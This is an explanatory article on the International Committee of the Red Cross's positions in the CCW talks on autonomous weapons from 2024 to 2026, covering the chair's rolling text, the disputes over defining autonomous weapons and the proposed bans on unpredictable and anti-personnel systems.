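# The ICRC and the 2024 "rolling text" on autonomous weapons

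## The Geneva talks and the ICRC's place in them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS), once activated by a person, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2024 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks, began to draft what an international instrument on them might contain. He called the draft a "rolling text" because he meant to revise it from session to session. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) attended the formal sessions but had no say in the decisions. It argued for a broader definition of autonomous weapons than some states wanted, bans on two kinds and limits on the use of all the others.

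### The Convention and the consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The Convention itself contains only general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, of which there are five so far. One of these, adopted in 1995, banned blinding lasers before they came into use. The 128 states that have joined the Convention are called High Contracting Parties. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN members, in den Bosch says the membership matters a good deal because it includes all the major military powers. Three of these powers, the United States, Russia and China, never joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

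The parties decide by consensus, so a single state's objection can hold up a mandate, a report or one word in a report. In den Bosch defended the arrangement in the same briefing, saying he would rather take longer and keep everybody on board than end with a quick fix that has little support among the militarily significant states. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns for a ban, came to the opposite view after watching the March 2024 session. In *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, Acheson (2024) wrote that a handful of states clearly had no intention of ever allowing formal negotiations in the CCW, and that the majority should take the subject to another forum if the deadlock went on. The two views can be reconciled, because a CCW protocol could bring in the states most likely to build autonomous weapons, but any one of those states can prevent it from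 being adopted.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to call an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 Review Conference, one of the larger meetings that the parties hold about every five years, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), which started work in 2017 on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The ICRC objects to the word "lethal" and speaks of AWS.

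### The law behind the argument

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may attack only fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive.

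All of this takes judgement about a particular attack in particular circumstances. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement earlier and with less information. They know what kind of object will trigger the weapon, but not which object, or exactly when or where. States disagree on whether that difference calls for new law. The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), which in den Bosch issued on his own authority after the August session, records some delegations arguing that existing IHL can deal with any risk these weapons raise, and others replying that the weapons are unlike anything the present rules were written for.

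### What the ICRC is, and what it wants

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. It works with people wounded, detained or displaced in armed conflicts, and presents itself as neutral, impartial and independent. It works on weapons law partly because the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement give it the task of preparing developments in IHL, and partly because its staff see what weapons do to people. It appealed to governments to give up poison gas in 1918, and has pressed for limits on particular weapons many times since.

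The ICRC is an observer in the Group, as are states that have not joined the Convention, international organisations, universities and campaign groups. Observers may speak, submit working papers and propose wording, but they take no part in decisions. The Group decides by consensus, without voting, and the Chair can declare consensus over an objection from the ICRC but not over one from a High Contracting Party. An ICRC proposal therefore enters the text only if the Chair or a state takes it up and no state then insists on removing it. Seventy-five High Contracting Parties attended the August 2024 session, as did the ICRC, 19 non-governmental organisations and six academic organisations.

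The ICRC's position dates from 2021, when it recommended new, legally binding rules to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people (ICRC, 2021). For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene. Its case is partly ethical. In notes to the position, it quotes its 2018 report, which held that the loss of human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity might together preclude anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether. The ICRC has not asked for a general ban. In a June 2026 paper, it repeated that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers", and that it wants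 to stop the most unacceptable of them.

The two-tier approach, as diplomats call it, would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It had broad support in the Group in August 2024, but its supporters disagreed about which weapons to ban. The Chair's first tier covered weapons that are inherently incompatible with IHL. The ICRC also wanted to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which it rejects on ethical as well as legal grounds. A state could therefore support the two-tier approach and still oppose part of the ban the ICRC wanted.

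On 5 October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed directly to political leaders for states to open negotiations on a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026" (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

### The 2023 mandate and the calendar for 2024

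Six weeks later, the parties gave the Group a much more modest task. At their meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023, they told it to work out "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, but not to decide the instrument's nature in advance (mandate reproduced in United Nations, 2025). "Elements" meant building blocks, so the Group was not to write the instrument itself. The clause about its nature left open whether the result would be a treaty or a political declaration, which allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to agree on the text. In den Bosch said in 2025 that a legally binding instrument went beyond his mandate. For the first time, the Group had three years to work. It had to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could.

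The order of events in 2024 matters for anyone reading the ICRC's remarks, because the document in front of it changed.

| Date in 2024 | Meeting or document | What the participants worked from |
|---|---|---|
| 4–8 March | First session | A compilation of states' replies to the Chair's questions |
| 7 and 17 May | Online consultations for High Contracting Parties | Proposals on the definition, then IHL |
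| 6 June | Online consultation for observers | The Chair's account of the states' discussions |
| 7 June | Online consultation for High Contracting Parties | IHL and possible new rules |
| 26 July | First rolling text | |
| 26–30 August | Second session | The rolling text |
| 8 November | Revised rolling text | |

The Chair had not yet produced a draft in March. Delegations discussed one another's submissions, and the Chair's team summarised the proposals. The ICRC's statements that week and on 6 June were therefore advice on what a text should contain. It could not respond to the Chair's wording until August, when that wording was still changing. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) includes new versions of the definition dated 27, 28 and 30 August.

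The ICRC also sent a written submission to the UN Secretary-General in March 2024, for a report on autonomous weapons that the General Assembly had requested. The submission explains the ICRC's reasoning at greater length than its statements at the Geneva talks do, but it is not evidence of what the ICRC told the Group.

### The opening statement in March

In its opening statement to the Group, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), the ICRC said it saw momentum towards binding rules. Its main evidence was a General Assembly resolution from the previous autumn, tabled by Austria and 43 co-sponsors and supported by 164 states. It also mentioned the joint call, a regional conference in Manila the previous December, and further conferences due that spring in Vienna and Freetown.

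This was a fair count of governments, but as a forecast for the CCW it left out the consensus rule, and Acheson's account of the same week shows how much that mattered. Russia's delegation argued that there was nothing special about autonomous weapons and complained that the states pressing for prohibitions were living in another universe. Israel's delegation denied that anyone could define a level of human interaction below which a weapon is unlawful in itself. The American delegation said the problem was the misuse of weapons, not any particular weapon. Acheson writes as a committed opponent of all three governments, and the inferences about their motives are Acheson's own, but the positions match what Russia and the United States defended in 2026.

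The ICRC's second point concerned the technology. It said that several companies claimed their armed drones could strike autonomously, and that some claimed the drones had already done so in current conflicts. It called these claims of use extremely difficult to verify, but added, "our assessment is that the infrastructure does exist". This concerns capability and does not confirm that any autonomous strike had taken place. The ICRC did not explain how it had reached the assessment. Manufacturers have an interest in exaggerating what their drones can do, so their claims alone would be weak support. Acheson reports that the American delegates that week indicated that the US military already operated fully autonomous weapon systems and considered them lawful. This lends the assessment some more support, but how much depends on what the delegates counted as fully autonomous, since states were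 still arguing over whether existing defensive systems belong in the category.

The ICRC remarked that the mandate's timeline was long and warned against complacency. It asked the Group to build on its 2023 conclusions and spell out which autonomous weapons could never comply with international law, which others states must prohibit, and which restrictions "specific to autonomous weapons" the rest needed. Russia and the United States disagreed with the ICRC about the need for such specific restrictions. States that saw no need for new law would have been satisfied with a text that repeated the general rules of IHL and added that they apply to autonomous weapons, but the ICRC wanted more. It also pointed out that the Group need not start from nothing, as states had already put concrete language into their working papers.

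### The separate consultation of 6 June

Between the two sessions, the Chair held separate online consultations for the High Contracting Parties, on 7 May, 17 May and 7 June, and for observers, on 6 June. Varella (2024) recorded in *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* that both groups had previously attended the same consultations. At the observers' meeting, the ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and the advocacy organisation Article 36 pointed out this change and reminded the Chair that several states had spoken in favour of civil society's participation.

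The complaint had merit. Observers learned what states had proposed in May from the Chair's summary, and could not answer a delegation directly while it was still forming its view. This was a real loss for the ICRC, which depends on persuading states to adopt its language, and it came in the weeks before the Chair wrote his first draft. But the Chair did gather observers' views on the definition and IHL before drafting, and the ICRC used the meeting to make some of its most detailed suggestions of the year. Varella paraphrases these suggestions, so the ICRC's exact words that day are less certain than those of its published statements.

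In den Bosch replied that he would consider the point for the future, and promised that the August session would follow the March format, with observers taking part in the deliberations. He kept that promise, but the separate meetings continued. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported another online consultation with observers on 28 January 2026.

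### From the rolling text to the decision of November 2026

The Group revised the text for two more years. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings since March 2024. In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week and called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record of the meeting. Austria's delegate congratulated him but said the outcome was well below Austria's expectations, because a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the Group should continue.

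The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives an almost hourly account of the drafting. A clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday evening the supporters were making concessions, and the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty and blames Russia above all, partly because of what delegates told one another in the corridors. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries, which he did not name, had objected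 to "negotiate" and that the parties had settled on "elaborate" (AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

The fullest account of the final document is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, which used the adopted version on the website of the UN's disarmament office. It dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day. The conference endorsed the September elements. The Group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the meeting of the High Contracting Parties in 2028. Its report must recommend what legal nature the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the same end date. Since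 2023, the Group has moved from writing elements to writing the instrument itself. The instrument's legal force is still undecided, and every party will again have to agree to the 2028 recommendation.

Spoljaric and Guterres had renewed their joint call in August 2026, when it was already clear that states would not conclude a treaty that year. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Most states had already backed negotiations. On 29 October, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which unlike the CCW can decide by majority, 163 states had voted to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Five had voted against, including the United States and Russia.

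## What counts as an autonomous weapon

Any instrument the Group writes from 2027 will apply only to weapons that fit its definition. A state that dislikes a rule can therefore try to narrow the definition instead of changing the rule, which is why delegations have spent so much time since 2024 on a few words in one paragraph. The Group calls this paragraph a characterization, meaning a working definition that later negotiators may change.

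### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* of March 2024 gives the fullest account. It defines an AWS as a weapon system that is "designed to select and engage one or more targets" and can do so "without the need for human intervention after activation". After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares this with a target profile, which is a general pattern chosen by a person, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, or its speed and direction. If the two match, the weapon applies force without anyone having chosen that particular vehicle.

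An autonomous weapon, as the ICRC defines it, does not need AI. The ICRC says that the weapon may be technically rudimentary. A landmine is one example, because once someone arms it, anything heavy enough to trigger its pressure plate sets it off. The ICRC defines these weapons by what people no longer do, because its concerns arise from that and because a definition tied to one technology would go out of date with it. The resulting category is very wide. It includes weapons that armed forces already use, such as the "active protection" systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, so the states that own such weapons have a reason to resist the definition.

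The ICRC lists missile defence systems among existing weapons that match the description or "have modes that operate in this manner". In automatic mode, the radar detects an incoming object, the computer compares its speed and path with the target profile, and the launcher fires. If the crew has to pick out each object and order each shot, the system is not working autonomously. Whether it is still an AWS then is less clear. The word "designed" suggests it is, since its makers built it to fire by itself, but the ICRC's remark about modes suggests the answer depends on the mode in use.

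Loitering munitions fly over an area until they find a target to dive into. The ICRC says that only "certain" ones are autonomous weapons. A munition that circles on its own until its seeker detects a particular kind of radar qualifies, but one that an operator steers onto a vehicle by video does not.

A program that ranks possible targets for an officer, who then decides what to attack, falls outside the definition, because autonomy in decision support does not by itself make a system an AWS. Article 36 accepts this boundary, but in a statement to the Group on 27 August 2024, published in its *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), it said that such tools were reportedly already contributing to serious civilian harm by eroding human decision-making. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is still formally choosing the target. The ICRC's submission partly addresses this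 by disregarding any human action that does not "materially affect" how the weapon selects or engages targets, but someone would still have to decide when an approval is too cursory to count.

### Two formulations between the sessions

In its opening statement to the Group in March 2024, the ICRC discussed bans and restrictions but not the definition. On 6 June, at the online consultation for observers, it commented on two formulations that states had compared on 7 May. As Varella recorded them, the first described LAWS as "a weapons system that can select and engage a target without human intervention". The second described a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

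The first definition is close to the ICRC's, although it does not mention activation. The second would leave out most of the weapons on the ICRC's list. "Unmanned" could exclude an automatic gun on a crewed warship, and "other than ordnance" would exclude mines and perhaps loitering munitions, which are also ordnance. The last phrase is the most restrictive, because an operator who sets the search area or watches a screen is arguably involved. A state could keep almost any weapon outside the definition by giving a person a small part in its operation.

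The ICRC, Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots supported the first formulation and thought it sufficient for the Group to move forward. The ICRC warned that notions like "fully autonomous" would limit regulation to a small class of weapons and make it largely ineffective. The wording of the second formulation supports this warning. In den Bosch told the observers that the first formulation had also received more support from states.

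The ICRC repeated its opposition to the word "lethal" at the same meeting, but Varella does not record its reasons. According to the Chair's summary of the August session, states that wanted to delete the word argued that it has no basis in IHL and describes a consequence of using a weapon rather than a property of the weapon. They added that the CCW also protects people against excessive injury and indiscriminate effects, whether or not anyone dies.

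States that wanted to keep "lethal" noted that the word appears in the Group's mandate, and some said it was needed to keep defensive systems out of any future ban. Israel argued that including non-lethal force could draw the Group into fields such as law enforcement, which lie outside the CCW's mandate and expertise. China and India made similar remarks, according to *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024). Austria replied that the wide use of these systems in all kinds of contexts was one of the biggest problems and a reason to consider human rights law as well.

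The mandate argument is hard to answer inside the Group, which can work only on what the parties assigned to it. The argument about defensive systems is weaker. A ship's automatic gun that destroys missiles can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so lethality does not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. In den Bosch suggested a footnote explaining that the term covered weapons capable of causing death, injury, destruction or damage. Delegations considered it at length but did not agree.

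### The July 2024 draft

The first rolling text, of 26 July, followed the ICRC's preferred formulation. Its core sentence covered any weapon system that, once activated, could "select and engage a target" without "further intervention" by its operator. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed the sentence as broadly in line with the ICRC's proposed scope, apart from the word "lethal".

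A second sentence extended the description to weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without human involvement and judgement suited to the context. Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition over a valley. Twenty minutes later, its seeker detects an object that fits the target profile, and a button lights up on the operator's screen, which shows neither a picture of the object nor its location. The operator presses the button, and the munition strikes. The munition selected the target, and the operator had no information that could have been a reason to refuse. But the core sentence covers only weapons that need no "further intervention", and pressing the button is an intervention of a kind. If the Group drops the second sentence, a state can argue that the munition is outside the definition, and therefore outside every ban and limit that depends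 on it.

Some delegations made this point in August, and Article 36 supported the sentence as a safeguard against bad-faith readings. Others objected that "nominal human input" was open to different interpretations and could go elsewhere in the text, perhaps among the prohibitions. The first objection has some merit, since the draft did not explain how much input is more than nominal. But moving the phrase would not solve the problem, because a prohibition on LAWS applies only to weapons that already count as LAWS. The ICRC's own test, whether the human action materially affects selection or engagement, is also imperfect. It works well for a button that merely acknowledges a strike already under way, but less well for one that must be pressed before the weapon strikes.

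The draft then excluded mines, unexploded ordnance, munitions that a person guides manually or by remote control, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Most of these exclusions are uncontroversial, but the ICRC's submission names mines as an example of an AWS, and Article 36 pointed out that they also fit the draft's own core sentence. The case for excluding mines is that other treaties already deal with them, including a comprehensive ban on anti-personnel mines. Excluding them avoids regulating the same weapon twice, but this argument doesn't show that mines work differently from the weapons the draft covers. The draft also did not define "mine", which left room for argument about whether the exclusion applies to newer weapons that lie in wait and then launch something at a passing vehicle.

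### The revisions of August 2024

The characterization took up nearly three days of the August session, according to Stop Killer Robots. In den Bosch issued revised versions on 27, 28 and 30 August, the last in the final hours of the meeting.

His summary describes the main proposals and changes but doesn't date them all. One proposal was to add "identify" to "select and engage". Delegations asked whether a weapon would have to perform all the listed functions to qualify, in which case each added function would narrow the definition. Another proposal was to add "as part of an attack", which some feared would also narrow it. Replacing "operator" with "user" or "human user" had considerable support, because an "operator" could be another system. The word "military" was also added to the draft, despite concerns from Australia, Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba and Panama. Costa Rica complained that each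 new version further confined autonomous weapons to the military sphere.

The version of 30 August left out "nominal human input". Panama protested that this phrase and "human intervention" had been removed although most delegations in the room supported them, while wording that several delegations had opposed the day before was still there. Panama also found language in the text that nobody had discussed in plenary. Panama and Costa Rica said they had not taken part in the Chair's consultations. The ICRC similarly complained that most delegations had not seen exactly how wording from closed meetings was produced.

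This is the only ICRC remark on the definition that Varella reports in the editorial on the session. The editorial is not a full record, so the ICRC may well have commented on particular words too. Its complaint was about procedure, but the problem also affected the substance, because delegations can hardly offer a better phrase if they don't know which state asked for the existing one, or why. They also had about an hour left that Friday to try.

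Several delegations asked to go back to the 27 August revision, which seemed to have wide support, according to the summary by in den Bosch. Others defended the last version as the result of "attempts at compromising and bridging divergences", a view he attributes to them and does not state as his own. Varella, who writes for a group that campaigns for a ban, thought each version was significantly weaker than the one before. That is plainly right about nominal human input, since the last version removed a safeguard without replacing it. Four issues remained unresolved, according to in den Bosch: the point in a weapon's life at which autonomy appears, the distinction between military and dual-use systems, the meaning of lethality, and whether to list exclusions at all.

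### From November 2024 to the draft report of 2026

Many autonomous weapons consist of separate parts, and the radar may be on one vehicle, the computer in another and the launcher some distance away. The revised text of 8 November 2024 therefore used the phrase "integrated combination", as Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The definition remained contentious through the following year, and Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counted it among the key disagreements after the September 2025 session.

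The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It had to be able to identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". Three changes brought the text closer to the ICRC's view than the August 2024 dispute might have suggested. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, as someone does when choosing a target profile. It also counted if its use only injured people or damaged objects, so the word "lethal" remained in the name but had little effect. The text also dropped the list of exclusions, so mines were no longer expressly outside the definition, though states might still exclude certain types of systems later.

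The clause on nominal human input was not restored. Without it, a state could still argue that pressing the button in the valley example counted as intervening in the execution of the task.

By the summer of 2026, the draft had a new exclusion for systems where the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), issued that August, nevertheless called the characterization in paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and said that it "must not be weakened or reduced in scope". The ICRC had argued against the word "lethal" for years but was now defending a text that included it. Its wish to preserve the text as a baseline for negotiations helps to explain this, as does the provision that injury or damage was enough for a system to count.

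### The last week of drafting

States reopened the paragraph on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, the American delegate insisted that the definition had to include lethality. South Africa's delegate wanted the weapon to "positively identify" its target, to add certainty and reliability. Oddly, that requirement could have excluded a weapon too crude to identify anything reliably. France's delegate preferred a broad definition that did not judge the weapons it covered and left the bans and limits to later paragraphs.

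The ICRC wanted to change the new exclusion from "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". In the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the delegate of Bangladesh explains that under the first wording a person might name a broad category and let the weapon choose individual targets within it, while under the second a person must have determined each target. Panama and Colombia also backed the ICRC's wording, and New Zealand thought it could be a helpful clarification. In den Bosch had chosen the other order deliberately because he thought there was no need to mention a group if every target was specific.

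Brazil's delegation raised a related concern, which Ireland's took up, that an operator's choice of target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches and the farther it travels. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to depend also on the circumstances in which the weapon engages the target. Israel's delegate replied on 1 September that what matters is who determines the target, not when. China's delegate said that weapons set off by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that their operators can never know the moment of engagement in advance. Requiring operators to determine it would extend the definition to many weapons that China does not regard as autonomous. The ICRC's submission treats one such weapon, the mine, as autonomous because its user does not control the moment of engagement.

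Delegations found it harder to agree on in den Bosch's proposal to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence. Israel, Japan and Greece supported the addition, while Canada, Norway, Belgium and Denmark preferred or could accept plain "force" (United Nations transcript, 1 September). Belgium's delegate warned that the addition might exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. The next morning, in den Bosch reported only "some progress" from an evening of informal talks (United Nations transcript). On Thursday he asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 out of the plenary reading because it might still change (United Nations transcript, 3 September).

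### Do states agree on what it means?

The report of 4 September 2026 describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be able to perform all three functions, from identification to engagement, without intervention from its operator and "in a way that results in loss of life".

The reference to loss of life was a defeat for the ICRC and others who had opposed the word "lethal", because it made lethality a condition in the opening sentence. How much this condition excludes depends on the word "capable". Before the adoption, in den Bosch stated for the record that this word applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement (United Nations transcript, 4 September). On that reading, the definition covers a weapon that can kill, even when its user sends it against an empty truck, but not one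 that can only injure or disable. Missile defence is harder to classify than it was under the ICRC's definition, because a system able to hit a crewed aircraft would qualify, while one that could stop only small rockets might not.

In den Bosch also said that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's intended purpose or primary function. In this respect the final wording is broader than the ICRC's March 2024 wording, which covered weapons "designed" to select and engage targets. Under the final wording, a state cannot exclude a weapon from the definition by saying it was built for something else.

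He explained that in the exclusion, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system still counts as a LAWS. This gave the ICRC only part of what it had wanted from its reordering of the words, because personnel can identify a formation without singling out every vehicle in it. Norway's delegate had given the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road.

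In den Bosch had told the Group that "operating together" means the same as "functionally integrated" and merely avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that such explanations settle the matter, and gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could be said to operate together. In a network where the sensors that find, check and pass on targets change from one moment to the next, it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. If all of them do, states may have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari does not consider this breadth a flaw in itself, but thinks it is unclear whether states intended it.

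His doubt is justified, because the Group changed the phrase to get past a disagreement about meaning, and states can continue that disagreement over the new words. The Chair's explanations are evidence of how he understood the text, but they are not in the paragraph itself. Right after he gave them, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that her government regards the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, as paragraph 25 provides.

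## Which autonomous weapons to ban

A weapon is not unlawful just because it fits the definition. The ICRC's case for banning unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons starts from the existing obligations under IHL of anyone who uses a weapon.

### Control over effects

In its March 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC points to two existing duties. An attacker must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects; otherwise the attack is indiscriminate. An attacker must also form a reasonable expectation of the civilian harm, which requires some idea of what the weapon will hit. The ICRC accepts that these duties "do not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon system itself" at every stage, but they do require control over the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

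When a warship's crew switches on an automatic gun for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea, the crew does not choose which incoming missile the gun fires at, but it knows roughly everything the gun could hit. Near a busy airport, it would have much less control over the effects. Control depends on the weapon's design and on where, when and against what someone uses it, so the ICRC seeks it through a combination of bans and limits. The ICRC wanted the principle of control to guide the drafting even if the instrument never mentioned "human control" as a requirement. Varella reported that on 6 June the ICRC told the Chair that control was an overarching concept that should guide specific prohibitions and restrictions. At the same meeting, Stop Killer Robots wanted a ban on every system that does not allow "meaningful human control".

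The ICRC's approach of banning specific weapons has a practical advantage, because governments can all endorse human control and mean different things by it. Russia's delegate told the CCW's parties in September 2026 that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, and that each state should decide on its forms and methods (United Nations transcript). A rule that only required human control would leave room for that interpretation. The disadvantage of specific bans is that they cover only the weapons their drafters thought of.

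### Weapons that users cannot predict

The ICRC proposes banning the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of unpredictable autonomous weapons. A weapon would be banned unless a human user can understand, predict and explain how it will function in any normal or expected circumstances, in particular what will trigger it to apply force. The user must also be able to predict and limit the weapon's effects in those circumstances, as IHL requires.

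A munition might search farmland for tanks for three hours, using targeting software that keeps learning in flight. After passing several tanks hidden under netting, it might give more weight to the netting and less to the turret, and begin to treat covered farm machinery as a match. At launch, the user could describe the munition's current target profile, but not the one it would apply two hours later. The weapon therefore fails the test of predictable functioning. It also fails the test of predictable effects, because a user who does not know that farm machinery can trigger a strike cannot estimate how many farmers will be standing next to it.

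If the same munition were used over an area of sea containing only enemy warships, it could not hit anything civilian, whatever it learned. The user could therefore limit its effects but still could not say what would trigger it. The ICRC's wording would ban this use too, although a rule based only on effects would allow it.

Software that stops learning before launch is a harder case. Even when a trained network's behaviour no longer changes, engineers often cannot explain why it classifies one image as a tank and another as a bus. *Autonomous weapons* (2023), an ICRC statement issued after the Group's May 2023 session, said that the ICRC's proposed ban would cover weapons that go on learning what to attack after launch, and might extend to every autonomous weapon controlled by machine learning. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper of December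 2025, compares using a system whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing".

That comparison seems too strong for a system with a long record of tests. An army may know from thousands of trials how often its software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier without knowing why, and the ICRC asks for prediction only with "a reasonable degree of certainty". There is still a good reason to want an explanation, because trials take place in known conditions, and a user who doesn't know what the software responds to cannot tell whether snow, smoke or an enemy decoy will disrupt it. The paper raises a similar doubt about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander could predict only as a range of probabilities, although gunners also rely on probabilities and have measured how widely their shells scatter.

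### Weapons that target people

The other proposed ban applies to autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ban would cover weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not load the profile of a walking soldier into a munition built to hit vehicles. A munition that targets tanks would fall outside the ban, even though there are people inside the tanks.

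The legal argument is that a person's protection under IHL can change after launch. A commander may launch a weapon with good grounds to believe that everyone in a trench is an enemy fighter. Forty minutes later, one of them is unconscious and another has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. IHL now protects both, but the commander may not know that anything has changed.

The December 2025 paper explains why sensors would struggle to make up for this. There is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a weapon may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Whether a civilian may be attacked can also depend on motive. The ICRC says a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected,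 but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while doing so. The paper adds that an army may violate the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors if it uses swarms of such weapons that cannot recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

This is a strong case for severe limits, but less clearly one for a complete ban. An artillery shell cannot recognise a surrender either, and the law judges the gunner on what was reasonably foreseeable at the time of firing. But the gunner chooses where the shell will land, usually only moments ahead, while an autonomous weapon may strike much later and in a place its user has never looked at. Most of that difference disappears if the user activates the weapon for one minute inside a closed military zone. The ICRC itself claims only that it is hard to envisage realistic combat situations in which these weapons would not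 pose a significant risk of violations. It also notes in the 2025 paper that states have used treaties to regulate weapons that the general rules of IHL would not forbid in every case.

Better sensors could weaken the legal argument but would not affect the ethical one. The ICRC argues that killing people through a machine process undermines the human agency of those who use force and the dignity of those killed. Nobody decides that a particular person should die, even though someone decides to launch the weapon. A sceptic could reply that a bomber crew doesn't know the people below it either. The argument from dignity, taken alone, would also support a wider ban than the one the ICRC wants, because a tank's crew can die through the same machine process as a soldier on foot.

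Precedent gives the ICRC a better reason to limit the ban to autonomous weapons used against people. States have banned anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body, but have kept similar weapons for use against objects. Armies can apply that distinction. The ICRC also says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and that a ban would work best before this changes.

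### The prohibitions of July 2024

The first rolling text, which the United Nations reproduced in the Chair's summary, had five prohibitions followed by a sentence on predictability.

| Wording of July 2024, in summary | How it compares with IHL and the ICRC's bans |
|---|---|
| Bans LAWS that nobody can use in compliance with IHL | Restates IHL |
| Bans the use of LAWS that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or are inherently indiscriminate | Restates IHL |
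| Bans attacks on civilians or civilian objects with LAWS | Restates IHL |
| Bans deployment or use if the user cannot anticipate and control the effects, as IHL requires in the circumstances | Close to the part of the ICRC's test that concerns effects |
| Bans LAWS that operate without appropriate control or human judgement | Partly overlaps with the ban on unpredictable weapons; depends on the meaning of "appropriate" |
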